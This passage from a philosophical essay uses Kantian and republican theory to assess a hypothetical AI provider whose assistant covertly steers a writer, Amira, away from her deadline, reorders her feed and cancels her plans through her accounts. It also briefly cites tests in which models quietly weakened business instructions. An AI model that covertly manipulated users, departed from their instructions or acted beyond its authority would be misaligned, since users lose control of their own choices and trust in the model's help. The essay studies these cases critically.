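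Scholars disagree about how far right can be separated from the rest of Kant's ethics. Brecher and Hirsch, who edited *Law and Morality in Kant* (2026), describe one camp that follows Ripstein in grounding right on external freedom alone, and another that derives it from the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme moral principle. Wood admires Ripstein's book but finds its treatment of the connection between right and ethics unclear and perhaps inconsistent. Flikschuh, in *Innate right in Kant*, rejects the now influential reading of the innate right as a basic right to free choice from which all other rights follow. Messina thinks the innate right protects people only from obligations that others lay on them, so it does not cover all coercion. On that reading, the complaint against the dentist would need another basis. These disputes affect how much of Ripstein's theory can be attributed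 to Kant. The intuition that the dentist wronged his patient does not depend on how they are resolved, but the theory also has to explain that intuition.

### The charge of circularity

Valentini, in *Kant, Ripstein, and the Circle of Freedom* (2012), leaves Kant's texts aside and examines whether Ripstein can do what he promises, which is to derive every right from the right to freedom. She argues that he reasons in a circle:

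1. The right to freedom grounds all other rights.
2. It is a right to be independent of the will of others.
3. Independence is the ability to use one's own means for one's own purposes, securely unhindered by others.
4. One's own means and purposes are those to which one has a right.
5. So the right to freedom is a right to use the means, and pursue the purposes, to which one has a right.

The fourth step causes the trouble, but Ripstein cannot simply drop it. Police who stop a thief prevent him from using his actual abilities to pursue his actual purposes, and hardly anyone would say that they violate his right to freedom. Yet with the fourth step, we have to know what belongs to whom before we can tell who is free. In an example Valentini adapts from Ripstein to show this, Sam opens a shop next to John's and undercuts his prices. Ripstein holds that John has suffered no wrong and is still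 his own master. That follows only if market exchange creates entitlements whatever its results, which some theories of justice, including John Rawls's, deny.

Ripstein's reply, *Form and Matter in Kantian Political Philosophy* (2012), maintains that the account looks circular only to someone who misunderstands what a Kantian right is. He says that Kantian rights are partly indeterminate, but harmlessly so. The 2004 article helps to explain why he might think this. You may take a thing that its owner has abandoned, but no principle of freedom specifies how long it must lie unused before it counts as abandoned. Honest people will draw the line in different places, so they need a legislature and courts to draw one line for everybody. On this view, independence explains why people need a complete list of who owns what, and what is wrong with overriding it, but it was never supposed to generate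 the list.

Wright is not satisfied by appeals to institutions. If institutions determine what people are entitled to, and freedom is the secure enjoyment of one's entitlements, then any consistent and complete set of entitlements will make everyone equally free. A legal system that gave users' calendars to the companies that host them would meet this standard of equal freedom, and so would one that did not. Wright accepts that an innate right to one's own bodily powers may limit this circularity, but only partly.

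The circle therefore matters more for some of the provider's acts than for others. A Kantian can say with confidence that nobody else may decide what happens to Amira's teeth. He can say the same of her calendar only by relying on the law and the calendar's terms of use. For her feed, he needs an argument that the feed, or a particular way of ordering it, is among her means, and the idea of independence does not supply one.

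Valentini also finds the definition counter-intuitive. If only violations of rights restrict freedom, a man justly jailed by a court has lost no freedom. It seems more natural to say that the court justly restricted his freedom. She proposes to separate what freedom is from how much of it each person should have. Everyone would have a right to a certain amount, set by further principles. Hiding posts about writing could then slightly reduce Amira's freedom without violating her rights, which is a plausible way to describe the case. But someone would have to measure freedom and decide how much is enough, and the provider could cite gains in wellbeing as a reason for settling on less, a reason Ripstein's version was meant to exclude.

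### Threats and empty shelves

The first of Wright's two further objections concerns threats. A gunman orders a woman to dance or be shot, and she dances. Ripstein classes such threats as usurpation, on the grounds that the gunman has chosen the woman's purpose for her. But by Kant's own account, nobody can choose another person's purpose. Her end is to stay alive, and she chooses dancing as the means, though a prouder person might refuse. Wright concludes that the threat is wrong because it wrongfully restricts her options, even though she still chooses between them. Ripstein can't easily accept this, since he says elsewhere that merely narrowing someone's options does not violate her freedom.

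Japa Pallikkathayil, a contributor to *Law and Morality in Kant*, agrees that people can choose ends only for themselves, but thinks the central idea survives, which is that others must leave a person's means available for her own use. The conclusions about the dentist and the cancelled session stay the same, because both cases involve means. The correction matters more for the quiet shaping of Amira's replies. If nobody can choose another person's purposes, the assistant can't violate Amira's independence by choosing hers, because she drops the deadline herself, however the assistant brought this about.

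The gunman is also a poor model for the assistant, because he exploits a want his victim already has, while the assistant would be shaping the wants themselves. In a footnote, Wright mentions brainwashing, torture, drugs and implants as things that might deform a person's capacity to choose, but sets them aside as not what Ripstein or Kant has in mind. A slanted conversation is much milder than any of these, but it isn't a threat either, so it falls between the cases the theory was built to handle.

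Her other objection uses the milk example again. Suppose Amira has decided to buy milk on her way home, at the only store she can reach that evening. She can choose this, rather than just wish for it, because she believes that she has enough money and that the store has milk. Then another customer takes the last quart. Amira's money is no longer enough to get her milk, and once she knows that, she can't rationally choose to buy it there tonight. By Ripstein's own account of choosing, the other customer seems to have removed part of her capacity to choose, which is supposed to identify an act as a wrong.

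Ripstein could answer that the milk on the shelf was never among Amira's means, just as the shade was never among the mushroom grower's. But this assumes that Amira was not entitled to the milk, which could be false. Wright points out that where a single store is the only accessible source of fresh food, people might be entitled to find milk in it. Readers think the other customer did nothing wrong because they assume that Amira has no such claim, so the example depends on the background account of rights that Valentini asked for. Similarly, ranking a revision clinic lower in a feed matters little when writers can find it in many other places. But if one platform were the only practical way to reach such help, or to find readers, its users might have a claim against the provider that the milk example leaves out.

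### Subjection or a changed context

Andrea Sangiovanni, the other critic whose charge of circularity Ripstein answered in 2012, questions the distinction behind the milk example. People get others to serve their interests in many ways: by touching them, making them offers, lying, coaxing, persuading, inducing weakness of will, or sharing only some of what they know. On Ripstein's Kantian view, the state may forbid acts that subject another person's will to one's own choice, but not those that merely change the context in which she acts. Sangiovanni argues that the idea of independence is not enough by itself to determine which acts are of which kind.

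Partial disclosure illustrates the problem. Suppose the assistant truthfully tells Amira that publishers often extend deadlines but omits that late books tend to lose their place in the catalogue. It has touched nothing she owns. The provider may have changed the context in which she decides, or it may have taken over the decision, and the definition of independence fits either description. To choose between them, we need a further view about deception, manipulation or what a speaker owes a listener. We would then rely on that view to settle much of what independence was supposed to settle.

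In her own, more modest account, Pallikkathayil takes freedom to consist in having effective rights against other people, and she does not try to derive property from it. She begins with the body. If others could treat Amira as one more thing to use, whatever was "hers" would really be theirs. For anything to belong to her, she must first belong to herself, and for an embodied being that means having rights over her body. On this view, it would be a mistake to say that such rights make people freer, because without them the idea of freedom would not apply.

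The exact content of even these rights is open. Pallikkathayil discusses Ripstein's case in which one person startles another at the edge of a cliff by shouting, without touching her. People cannot work out by reason alone how loud is too loud, or how near the edge is too near. No one person may decide this for everybody, because she would be claiming a power over others that they do not have over her. Pallikkathayil concludes that people have to settle such matters together, through a democratic procedure.

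An assistant's words are more like the shout than the fluoride. A shout reaches a person through her senses and damages nothing she owns, yet under some conditions it plainly wrongs her. If Pallikkathayil is right about who may set those conditions, a provider has no standing to set them for its users through its own policies, however thoughtful.

Her account also partly answers the worry that any set of entitlements would do. No legislature may take away what citizens need in order to share the authority to make law, including freedom of speech and association as well as food and shelter. This would rule out a law that let one company decide which citizens could discuss politics with each other, but it could allow several different rules about who controls a hosted calendar.

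## Whether showing or telling can violate independence

A Kantian objection to a feed or a chatty assistant has to deal with a passage in which Kant seems to side with the provider. In *Kant's Philosophy of Law*, an older English translation of the *Doctrine of Right*, he says that the innate right to freedom already includes telling people one's thoughts, recounting something to them and making them a promise, whether sincerely or not (6:238). His reason is that "it rests entirely upon these others whether they will believe". He adds in a footnote that in law an untruth counts as a lie only if it directly infringes another person's right, as when someone falsely alleges that a contract exists in order to deprive another person of what is his.

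Varden (2010), in *A Kantian Conception of Free Speech*, defends this permission. Someone who blocks your path hinders your movement. Someone who only tells you not to move does nothing of the kind, because you can walk past him. His words may give you a reason to stay, but you still choose, and everything you own is where it was. A provider can build a general defence on this:

1. Someone violates Amira's independence only by damaging, restraining or using her means.
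2. Words and pictures leave her means as they were, and she decides what to make of them.
3. To rank a feed or write a reply is to choose which words and pictures to put in front of her.
4. So ranking and advice only change the context in which she chooses, like the customer who buys the last quart of milk.

The defence does not depend on wellbeing, so if it works, it applies equally to a ranker that keeps Amira scrolling until 3 am and one that prompts her to go to bed.

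Varden excludes threats from the permission, because they announce a future wrong, and also noise that harms people's bodies, such as folk music played so loudly day and night that the neighbours cannot sleep. A phone that chimed every few minutes all night would wrong its owner in the same way, whatever it displayed. Varden also counts two kinds of lie as wrongs: lies told to get someone to agree to a contract, as when a seller misdescribes swampland in Florida, and defamation, because a person's reputation belongs to her.

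She also holds liars responsible for bad consequences, even when the lie violates no right. If you send a stranger the wrong way to the library as a joke, and somebody attacks her in a dangerous district along the route, you are partly responsible because you set the framework in which she acted. Similarly, if the assistant falsely told Amira that her publisher always grants extensions, and she lost her contract, the provider would share responsibility for the loss even if it had only changed the context in which she acted.

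### Lying to the murderer at the door

In September 1797, eight months after the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant published an essay on lying that seems to withdraw the permission. Wood (1996), in *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy (1797)*, explains that Kant was replying to the French politician Benjamin Constant, who had complained that a certain German philosopher's view of lying would make society impossible. Constant's example was a murderer who asks whether your friend, whom he is hunting, has hidden in your house. Kant answered that if you cannot avoid making a statement, you must not make a false one. The lie would not wrong the murderer, but it would be "a wrong inflicted upon humanity generally". Kant calls this a formal wrong because it violates the principle on which everyone's rights depend, rather than taking something from a particular person, as a material wrong does.

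If every falsehood were a formal wrong, the provider's defence would fail for any untrue reply, however trivial. Wood (2011), in *Kant and the right to lie*, argues that Kant's essay is only about declarations, Kant's term for statements that other people are entitled to rely on, such as testimony under oath or a warranty in a contract. Other falsehoods need not violate any duty of right. In his lectures, Kant allows you to mislead an enemy who takes you by the throat and demands to know where you keep your money. A murderer at the door could hardly ever demand a declaration either, so Wood thinks the famous example barely fits the principle it is supposed to illustrate.

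He prefers the case of a witness under oath who knows that a truthful answer will help to convict an innocent friend. On Kant's view she must still tell the truth, whether or not the person asking deserves it. Courts can't work without testimony that people are entitled to believe, and a witness who lies acts on a principle that would leave courts without any. This objection doesn't depend on her single lie shaking public confidence in trials.

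On this reading, little of what an assistant tells Amira about pacing or sleep counts as a declaration. The provider's statements about its own product are more likely to count. If the provider tells a regulator that it never uses calendar entries to rank posts, the regulator is entitled to rely on that, and a false statement would be a formal wrong even if no user lost anything by it. Wood thinks Kant and Constant were really concerned with what politicians tell the public, where there may be no particular victim. A large provider's public account of how it ranks posts is similar, since few of its users can check it.

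However, the essay applies only to statements. A provider that says nothing about its ranking has declared nothing, and an assistant could reduce Amira's interest in her deadline using only true remarks. Wood goes further in one place, saying that a person has a right to make certain choices without others deceiving her about the consequences of her options. If this right holds against every speaker, it is hard to reconcile with the permission at 6:238. It is easier to accept if it holds only against speakers she is entitled to rely on, but then we need to know who they are.

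### Sources that people cannot check

In *The Duty of Veracity*, Wright (2019) argues that freedom requires a legal duty of truthfulness, which she calls the duty of veracity, for experts on whom people depend. She builds on Kant's argument for property. Nobody could build a house if she had to hold or guard every plank, so the right to freedom requires that people be able to own things as well as hold them. Wright thinks knowledge works similarly. To decide where to build, a person may need to know whether the land floods, and for that she depends on surveyors. If surveyors could lie without wronging anybody, she would have no good reason to trust them and could use only what she could verify herself.

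Her other argument starts from Kant's view that a law is just only if everyone could consent to it. Consent has no authority unless it is informed, so people need access to what experts know. An official whose job is to tell the public about the law does this kind of wrong if he lies about it, while a private person who tells the same lie may not, because people who depend on the official are not really free to reject what he tells them. This is a strong reply to the provider because she accepts Kant's reason for permitting speech and identifies listeners to whom that reason does not apply.

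Amira is often such a hearer. She can judge whether a chapter drags, but she cannot check a prediction the provider made from millions of other people's records. By asking a question, she may also gain a claim that someone who only overheard the answer would not have. Wright describes trust in testimony as an exchange of promises, in which a question can be an offer to believe the answer and the person who replies promises to tell the truth.

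The duty would also apply if the provider influenced Amira openly, by telling her what it predicts. Wright discusses a doctor who says a treatment is safe when she only reasonably believes it is. Most people would call the doctor negligent. The provider would make the same mistake if it relied on a weak correlation to tell Amira she would be happier if she wrote less. It would have to tell her that this is only an estimate, and how often such estimates are wrong.

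Wright's case for a legal duty is incomplete. She allows that people might trust an expert who had a clear incentive to be truthful, and a provider may have that incentive if its users can compare its answers with a competitor's. How much the law has to add is therefore partly an empirical question. The argument from consent also concerns knowledge that people need to judge public laws. In one of her examples, a fossil-fuel lobbyist tries to confuse the public about climate change. People don't need to know whether one novelist keeps her deadline to judge public laws, so Amira's complaint has to rest on the argument from freedom.

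That argument does seem to show that a source wrongs a user when it invites reliance and then lies about something the user cannot check. It may also cover some omissions, because Wright treats access to relevant information as a condition of valid consent. It might apply to the earlier case, in which the assistant mentioned deadline extensions but not the risk to the book's place in the catalogue. If Amira has no other way to find out about that risk, she is hardly free to reject an account that she doesn't know is incomplete.

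### Rankings and assertions

A hidden ranking does not even give Amira a picture to reject. When a post about revision drops from third place to fortieth, she has never heard of the post, and nobody has told her anything she could dismiss as she might dismiss an argument for going to bed. Kant permits speech because hearers can decline to believe it. The second step of the provider's defence is therefore false of hidden rankings, because they give her no claim to believe or disbelieve.

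Even though the ranking tells Amira nothing, it may not wrong her. A bookseller who moves the writing manuals to the basement also tells his customers nothing, but he doesn't need a special permission to speak, because the shelves are his. The provider can drop the comparison with speech and argue that the feed is likewise its own. Amira would still have to show that she had a right to the order of the posts.

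Amira's case is stronger when the ranking answers a question she has asked. Suppose she asks a librarian for everything the library has on pacing a novel, and he brings nine of the ten books because he thinks the tenth would keep her up. She will believe, falsely, that those nine are all the library has. Search results can mislead her in the same way. An unlabelled feed generally doesn't answer a question, but a heading can make it do so. If the feed is headed "newest first", a provider that lowers posts about writing to protect Amira's sleep has told her something untrue. The heading "Picked for you" would protect her much less, because almost any order could fit it.

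### What the provider has promised

A promise gives Amira a more definite complaint. Kant includes another person's promised act among the things that can be mine, even before it is due. According to Wood, this right arises when one person promises and the other accepts, and only then does a failure to perform deprive someone of what is hers. Suppose the provider offers a setting that shows every post from the accounts a user follows, and Amira pays for it. The provider then owes her every post. If it drops some of them after 11 pm, it is withholding something that belongs to her, and she can say so without a theory about who owns a feed.

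The same reasoning applies to the assistant. If the provider has promised that the assistant will follow users' instructions, and Amira tells it to help her meet her deadline, then the provider breaks that promise if the assistant's replies are designed to make her lose interest in the deadline, even if every sentence is true and kindly meant. If the provider already intended to depart from her instructions when it took her money, it has also told the kind of contractual lie that Varden illustrates with the swampland. The reasoning about broken promises also applies to the models, mentioned earlier, that quietly weakened business instructions in AlShikh's tests.

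Secrecy makes the breach worse. An assistant that openly refuses to discuss chapters after midnight may also be breaking a promise, but Amira knows about it, so she can insist on what she was promised, ask for her money back or use a different assistant. If the assistant only pretends to help, she has no reason to do any of this.

The argument's weakness is that it depends on a definite promise. Kant describes the right as one to a particular act, and a slogan about helping people to flourish does not commit the provider to one. The principles that AI companies publish for their models mostly describe how a company wants a model to behave, not what the company owes any one user. A provider that writes its own terms of service can also promise very little, which gives it considerable control over when users can make this complaint.

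### The phone, the data and the user's attention

Even without a promise, a display would violate Amira's independence if it used her means for a purpose she had not set. Under Kant's test, a thing is mine if anyone who used it without my consent would wrong me.

By this test her phone is hers, but she opened the app to see posts, and the provider chooses them on its own computers. She would have a better complaint if the app did something to her phone that she hadn't opened it to do. For example, it might dim the screen at 11 pm or switch off the alarm she had set for an early writing session. Either could be harmless, like the balloon on the sleeping man's toe, but the app would still be using something that belongs to her.

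Data is more complicated. Ripstein says that someone who rummages through my home or goods for purposes I do not share violates my freedom, and he does not require that anything go missing. Amira's draft chapters and diary entries are her papers, even if she keeps them in the cloud. She handed them over for editing and scheduling, so if the provider combs through them for signs of tiredness, it is rummaging. A record of which posts she opened is different, because the provider made it by observing its own service, much as a barista remembers a regular customer's order. Kant's account does not clearly give people a claim over what others have learned about them in this way, although a legislature could create one.

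So it matters where the welfare estimate comes from. The provider can base it on taps, which are in its own records, or on Amira's manuscript, which belongs to her. If it uses the manuscript, the wrong lies in reading the manuscript, and Amira would have the same complaint even if the provider then left her feed unchanged.

Some philosophers think that people also have a right over their attention. Chomanski (2022), in *Mental Integrity in the Attention Economy*, derives it from the right to bodily integrity, arguing that the reasons for protecting people's bodies from interference, such as their ownership of themselves and their interest in running their own lives, apply just as well to their minds, and that attention is central to almost everything a mind does. The right covers only significant interference that the person has not consented to. Talking loudly throughout a play violates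 it, but displaying a lurid headline on a newsstand does not. Distractions that are brief, rare or easy to avoid are usually too slight to count. Chomanski takes no position on whether online platforms routinely violate the right.

A feed that shows fewer posts about writing does not seem to violate independence. It removes posts that Amira might have read, and if a sleep guide appears instead, she can scroll past it. A reminder to go to bed that interrupted her writing every ten minutes would be much more likely to violate her independence. The broader right to mental integrity could matter more, because it might protect her from replies that slowly change what she cares about. Kant's language of means does not describe such replies well. But everyone who talks to Amira affects her mind, so we would need an account of manipulation to separate interference from ordinary conversation.

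The provider also has its own means, including its servers and ranking software. If Amira had a general right to a certain order of posts, she would control the provider's computers, much as the mushroom grower would have controlled his neighbour's garage. The provider therefore seems entitled to choose the order of a feed, unless it has promised otherwise. A law could change this, for example for a platform that people had no practical way to avoid.

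### Agents that can spend, send and cancel

An agent is an assistant that can act for a user as well as talk to her. It may be able to use her accounts to spend her money, send email in her name and cancel her bookings. The provider's defence fails here at the second step, because Amira can decide not to believe a message, but a bank transfer goes through whatever she believes.

Even if Amira's calendar is only a set of entries on the provider's servers, the provider's ability to edit it shows at most that it holds those entries. Kant distinguishes holding a thing from owning it. He argues that an apple is mine as property only if I can still call it mine after I have put it down. Amira gave the provider access so that it could schedule things for her, and this does not authorise it to use that access for any other purpose it chooses. Similarly, a neighbour who has her key so that he can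 water her plants may not use it to pour away the coffee that keeps her awake.

Acting through someone's accounts can also change what she owes other people. Wright distinguishes a permission, which a person has when she does no wrong by acting, from a power, which lets her change people's rights and duties by acting. A person uses a power when she buys, promises or resigns. If the agent writes to Amira's publisher in her name and gives up her place in the spring catalogue, it uses a power that belongs to her.

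It may even succeed. Wright mentions a trustee who breaches his duty to look after assets by carelessly selling them. Under American law, the buyer still becomes the owner. The publisher might likewise be entitled to rely on the email and give the place to another author. Amira can restore a cancelled calendar entry, but she may be unable to take back a message that somebody else has acted on.

The email also affects Amira's reputation. Varden reports that Kant thought a person has a good reputation innately, and that it depends only on what she herself has done. The agent has attributed to Amira a decision she never made. Appealing to her reputation partly avoids the charge of circularity against Ripstein, because a Kantian doesn't need the law or the provider's terms to show that her name is hers, although he does need them to show that her calendar is.

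An agent that acts through a user's accounts without her authority therefore clearly usurps her powers. As with the dentist and the fluoride, this is true even if she benefits. The agent might have won her a better deadline, but the decision to ask for one was still hers. Cases are harder when she gave the agent some authority but its limits are unclear. If she once told it to keep her week manageable, she and the provider could disagree in good faith about whether that covered cancelling a writing session.

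### The four acts as a matter of right

The provider violates no right of Amira's by openly telling her what it predicts, as long as it is honest about how uncertain the prediction is. Kant's permission covers cases like this. If the provider made the prediction by reading her private files without her agreement, that was a separate wrong, and telling her does not undo it.

Ranking posts about writing lower after 11 pm is not a violation either, if she has only opened an unlabelled feed on a service that promised her nothing about its order. It becomes one if the provider has promised a different order or told her it uses one. Keeping the ranking secret deprives the provider of one defence, but does not entitle her to the ranking she would have preferred.

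Quietly shaping the assistant's replies will often violate her rights, for example if the replies include lies about things she depends on the assistant to tell her, or if the provider has agreed that the assistant will follow her instructions. But suppose the assistant is free, the provider has promised her nothing, and the replies are true and omit only what she could easily find elsewhere. Then it is hard to identify anything of hers that the provider has taken or used, even if she abandons the novel.

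Cancelling the session violates her right to independence unless she authorised it. This is the firmest of the four verdicts, although the cancellation may do the least harm.

Many people will think this too lenient towards the shaped replies, but Kant also judged lying by ethical standards. Wood explains that, for Kant, a lie can violate the liar's duty to himself whether or not it infringes anyone's rights. The philosopher James Edwin Mahon argues that deception is morally worse than coercion, other things being equal, although most people assume the opposite. If he is right, shaping the replies could be the worst thing the provider does to Amira, even though cancelling the session remains the clearest violation of her rights. Mahon also denies that deception is permissible wherever coercion is. On his view, if Amira had gone three nights without sleep and a friend could rightly take her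 car keys, that alone would not justify the friend in tricking her into staying.

Wright points out that a deceived person cannot consent to share the deceiver's plan, because the plan works only while she doesn't know about it. This is an ethical reason to treat the two hidden acts differently. The late-night ranking would still work if the provider told Amira about it, and she might even ask to keep it. But if the provider told her that the assistant had been trying to make her lose interest in her novel, she would probably stop listening to it.

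## Consent and dependence on the provider

Cancelling Amira's writing session wrongs her unless she has authorised it. A provider will often claim that she has, because she accepted its terms, left a setting switched on, or picked a mode with a reassuring name. Whether any of these counts as authorisation depends on what it takes for two parties to agree.

### Offer and acceptance

In *Science of Right*, an older English translation of the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant divides the making of a contract into four acts. The first two are preparatory, as one person makes an offer and the other shows that it is welcome. Then one promises and the other accepts, and these two acts change what each has a right to. Neither person's will can make this change alone. Until the other accepts, the person who promised may take the promise back, however short the interval.

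*The "Common Will" of Offer and Acceptance* points out that acceptance always comes after the promise, which makes it puzzling how two wills can ever meet. Kant thought that people shake hands, or break a straw they are both holding, in a vain attempt to make the two declarations simultaneous. He answers that right disregards the gap in time and treats the declarations as a single joint act. Both must therefore concern the same thing, so if Amira accepts help with scheduling, she has not thereby accepted help with sleeping.

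Suppose a model gives a 95% chance that Amira would agree, if asked, to let the provider cancel her session after a run of short nights. The model may well be right, but Kant says there is no contract until the other person accepts, even if she is already willing. A more accurate prediction therefore gives the provider a good reason to ask, but brings it no closer to an agreement. Doctors treat unconscious patients on the assumption that they would agree, but those patients cannot answer, whereas Amira can answer on her phone.

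Modern law gives less weight to what people privately intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law* quotes a standard American definition of an offer as a show of willingness that justifies the other party in thinking that her assent will conclude the bargain. Acceptance is a show of assent, made in the way the offer invites. A person can therefore bind herself to terms she has not read. But the test is what each side had good reason to understand, which limits the provider too.

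Ripstein holds that consent matters only where an act would be wrong without it. A dinner guest who eats your food would be stealing it if you had not invited him. When you let him use your dishes, you make his use of them one of your own ends. So the provider needs Amira's consent to search her manuscript or edit her calendar, but not to reorder a feed it has made no promises about.

### Terms, defaults and modes

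Suppose Amira accepted terms under which the provider may use her information "to support your wellbeing". That phrase could cover anything from sending stretch reminders to cancelling a deadline. She could refuse only by going without the feed, the assistant and the calendar together, and she can withdraw only by closing her account. Her acceptance still shows that she agreed to become a customer on ordinary conditions, but it gives the provider no good reason to think she invited it to cancel her plans.

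A default requires no action from Amira. An update might let the assistant decline evening sessions, with a notice that anyone who keeps using the calendar agrees to this. The notice may be specific, and a setting may let her refuse now or withdraw later, but she has not accepted anything. *Contract as Exchange* describes a firm that keeps using a trademark after its licence would have expired, when the owner has offered a renewal. One might infer that the firm accepted the offer, since it would otherwise have no right to the trademark. Amira opens her calendar for the same reasons as before the update, so her doing so is no evidence that she accepted the change. Kant holds the stricter view that even openly giving up a thing does not transfer it to anyone else, so it is hard to see how silence could. A default order for the feed is unaffected because it needs no acceptance.

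Choosing a wellbeing mode comes closest to a contract in Kant's sense. Suppose the provider offers a user a mode that ranks posts about writing lower after 11 pm, reminds her once at midnight and leaves her calendar alone. She selects it and can switch back to the ordinary mode whenever she likes. She has clearly authorised the provider, and the late-night ranking carries out her own decision.

A vaguer offer would authorise less than it seems to. If Amira accepts a mode that promises only to do what is best for her, she lets it decide what is good for her as well as act on that decision. People delegate judgement to investment managers, for example, but they usually state their goal first. If Amira has not stated one, the provider could treat next month's welfare estimate as something she had already agreed to.

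What a person would lose by refusing also matters. Ripstein asks whether a professor may have his graduate students house-sit and preserve the vegetables from his garden. If much depends on the professor's goodwill, a student's consent is doubtful, even if the work does her no harm. Users' consent would be doubtful for the same reason if a provider kept its best model for people who accept the wellbeing mode. Withdrawing consent should also end the behaviour the assistant learned while the mode was on. If it has spent three months learning which subjects to steer Amira away from, it should stop steering her when she turns the mode off.

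### Sunday's instruction and Tuesday's

On Sunday afternoon Amira asks the provider to block her from the feed and the assistant at 11 pm every night that week. On Tuesday at 11:20 pm she orders the provider to lift the block.

On Sunday she expected to want to carry on, and she asked for help in stopping. If any later order can cancel that request, she has no way to commit herself, which was her purpose in making it. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) cites the philosopher Philip Pettit's remark that an alcoholic may thank you for locking up the drink. The lock removes an option but protects his choice to stay sober. Homer's Ulysses goes further and tells his sailors to tie him more tightly if he begs them to let him go.

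Kant's account of contract favours Amira's instruction on Tuesday to lift the block, whether or not she is wiser on Sundays. When the provider agreed to block her, it took on a duty to her but gained no right against her. A person can normally release someone from a duty owed to her, as when she tells a taxi driver that she no longer needs a ride. Amira does the same when she lifts the block. Adding "whatever I say on Tuesday" to her original request doesn't obviously change this, because the provider owes that promise to her as well. She may also know more on Tuesday, for instance if her editor has phoned to ask for the chapter by morning.

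A safe with a timer avoids part of this problem. Someone who sets the timer binds herself with her own property, and nobody has to refuse her when she changes her mind. If a friend holds the key instead, the friend has to refuse her, and so keeps her from what is hers. A provider that can lift the block is in the friend's position.

If Amira agrees on Sunday that an order to lift the block will take effect only after a delay, perhaps of twenty minutes, the provider can largely respect both instructions. After the delay, she may well have lost the wish to read one more post, but the editor's deadline will still apply. She can also agree release terms in advance, such as two immediate lifts a week, or a lift whenever a particular friend confirms that she needs one. Such terms work best if they require no judgement from the provider. If it had to decide whether Tuesday's reason was good enough,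 it would again be acting on its own view of her good. It would also have a stake in the answer, because it may earn more if she stays up and score better on its own measure of wellbeing if she sleeps.

If she hasn't agreed to a delay or to terms for release, the provider should follow Tuesday's order. The argument for favouring Sunday's request is a good reason to offer people ways to bind themselves, but it doesn't show that an ordinary request already binds them.

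There should also be limits on what a user can agree to give up. Ripstein notes that on Kant's view a person may not alienate her own person, as she would by selling herself into slavery. Blocking her feed after 11 pm for a week is far less serious. But a block with no end date on her email and bank account, which only the provider could lift, would give the provider ongoing control over much of her life.

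### The kind master

Suppose the provider treats Amira well. It lifts blocks when she tells it to and asks before it edits her calendar, and its users now sleep better. It could still change all of this overnight without consulting anyone. A slave with a benevolent master is in a similar position, and on Kant's account he is unfree however well he lives. Data on users' wellbeing doesn't address the objection that the provider has so much discretion, because it shows only how the provider has used it.

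Republican philosophers trace their idea of freedom to ancient Rome. One of them, Pettit (2026), says in *Domination and Subordination* that an agent dominates a person in a choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will. An employer who could fire people for their political opinions dominates them even if he lets them speak freely at election time, because they speak with his permission.

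Kant's independence concerns what a person's means are used for, whereas Pettit's non-domination concerns her choice between options. According to Pettit, one can interfere in a choice by removing an option, replacing it (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Misrepresenting an option includes manipulating how someone understands it. This covers the hardest case for Kant's account: if the assistant makes Amira's deadline look hopeless when it is not, the provider interferes with her choice without using anything she owns. If the provider can have the assistant do this whenever it likes, it dominates her in that choice even if the assistant has not yet slanted any replies.

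Not every such power is a serious wrong. Pettit reserves the strongest complaint for domination in the basic liberties, the choices that matter for flourishing in a given society, such as managing one's own affairs and communicating with others. For Pettit, people have enough protection when they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and they may not need any against trivial penalties. Control over the order of a feed probably falls below this threshold, but control over Amira's calendar and correspondence, and over what she believes about her own book, could easily exceed it. Pettit's theory needs legislation and courts to define the basic liberties, much as Ripstein's needs them to settle who owns what.

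Niko Kolodny argues that non-domination is unattainable, because any group of people might unite against you. Pettit replies by distinguishing what an existing agent can do from the possibility that an agent with that power will come to exist. Another company might buy Amira's provider and exploit its users, and she should worry about this only in proportion to how likely it is. But the provider can already retune the assistant, and on Pettit's view that power is objectionable even if the provider will probably never misuse it.

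Pettit adds that an agent has such a power only if it knows it does. A provider could therefore come to dominate its users by doing research. It cannot make people abandon their projects at will until it runs an experiment that shows which replies have that effect.

The agent that might dominate users is the company, not its software. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms have no will of their own and so cannot dominate anyone. Sparks and Jayaram accept that an algorithm can pass on the will of the people who made it, so a bank that uses one to decide on loans must still answer to the public.

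### Whether leaving is enough

Unlike a slave, Amira can leave, by cancelling her subscription tonight. Kolodny would give this a lot of weight, because he thinks inequalities of power are less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, when people can readily escape them. For him the real evil is ranking below another person, not being subject to another's power, and Pettit reports that he also thinks it makes no sense to say that a person ranks below a company. Kant's account leaves room for a similar reply. He allows people to work for wages under an employer's direction, and Kantians point out that a worker can leave for another employer. If providers compete, one that meddles too much will lose its users.

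The reply is strong where users can easily leave. Hamilton describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted adverts will not spoil the surprise. Hamilton counts this as a sign of domination, because the man changes his behaviour to suit a power he cannot hold accountable. But he escapes that power, at least for this purpose, by opening a different window, so it is hard to see him as dominated.

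It is harder for Amira to leave her assistant, because it has two years of her chapters and discarded plots and has learned how she likes to hear criticism. In the European Union, data-protection law often entitles her to a machine-readable copy of the data she has provided, but regulators do not read this as covering what a company has inferred about her. A rival's assistant may also make poor use of the file. If starting again would take her three weekends, she will stay as long as she minds the provider's treatment of her less than losing that time. She will put up with more as the assistant remembers more, because she would have more to rebuild elsewhere.

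Competition also does little to stop an assistant from secretly slanting its replies, because users don't switch providers over something they haven't noticed. And if all the large providers adopt the same practice, Amira may switch companies and still face it.

The comparison with the master therefore fits some parts of the service better than others. If Amira can revoke the assistant's access to her calendar immediately and without anyone's permission, the provider needs her permission to use it, which reverses the relation between master and slave. She could also give up the feed without losing much. The comparison fits best when an assistant knows her well and can influence her without her noticing, which is also when the freedom to leave protects her least.

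### A duty of loyalty

Pettit thinks that goodwill cannot end domination, and that people generally need laws that stop the powerful from interfering as they please. One legal model is the fiduciary, who must act in another person's interests because that person depends on them, as patients depend on doctors and clients on lawyers. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes holding conversational assistants, or the companies behind them, to this standard. Erickson argues that companies design assistants to seem attentive and competent, as an adviser would, and so take on an adviser's responsibilities.

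A fiduciary's central duty is loyalty, which forbids it to profit at the user's expense without her consent. An assistant that advises on small-business loans would have to tell users if payday lenders fund the company that provides it. The company could not harm users by selling or exploiting what they confide, and it would have to put their interests ahead of keeping them engaged.

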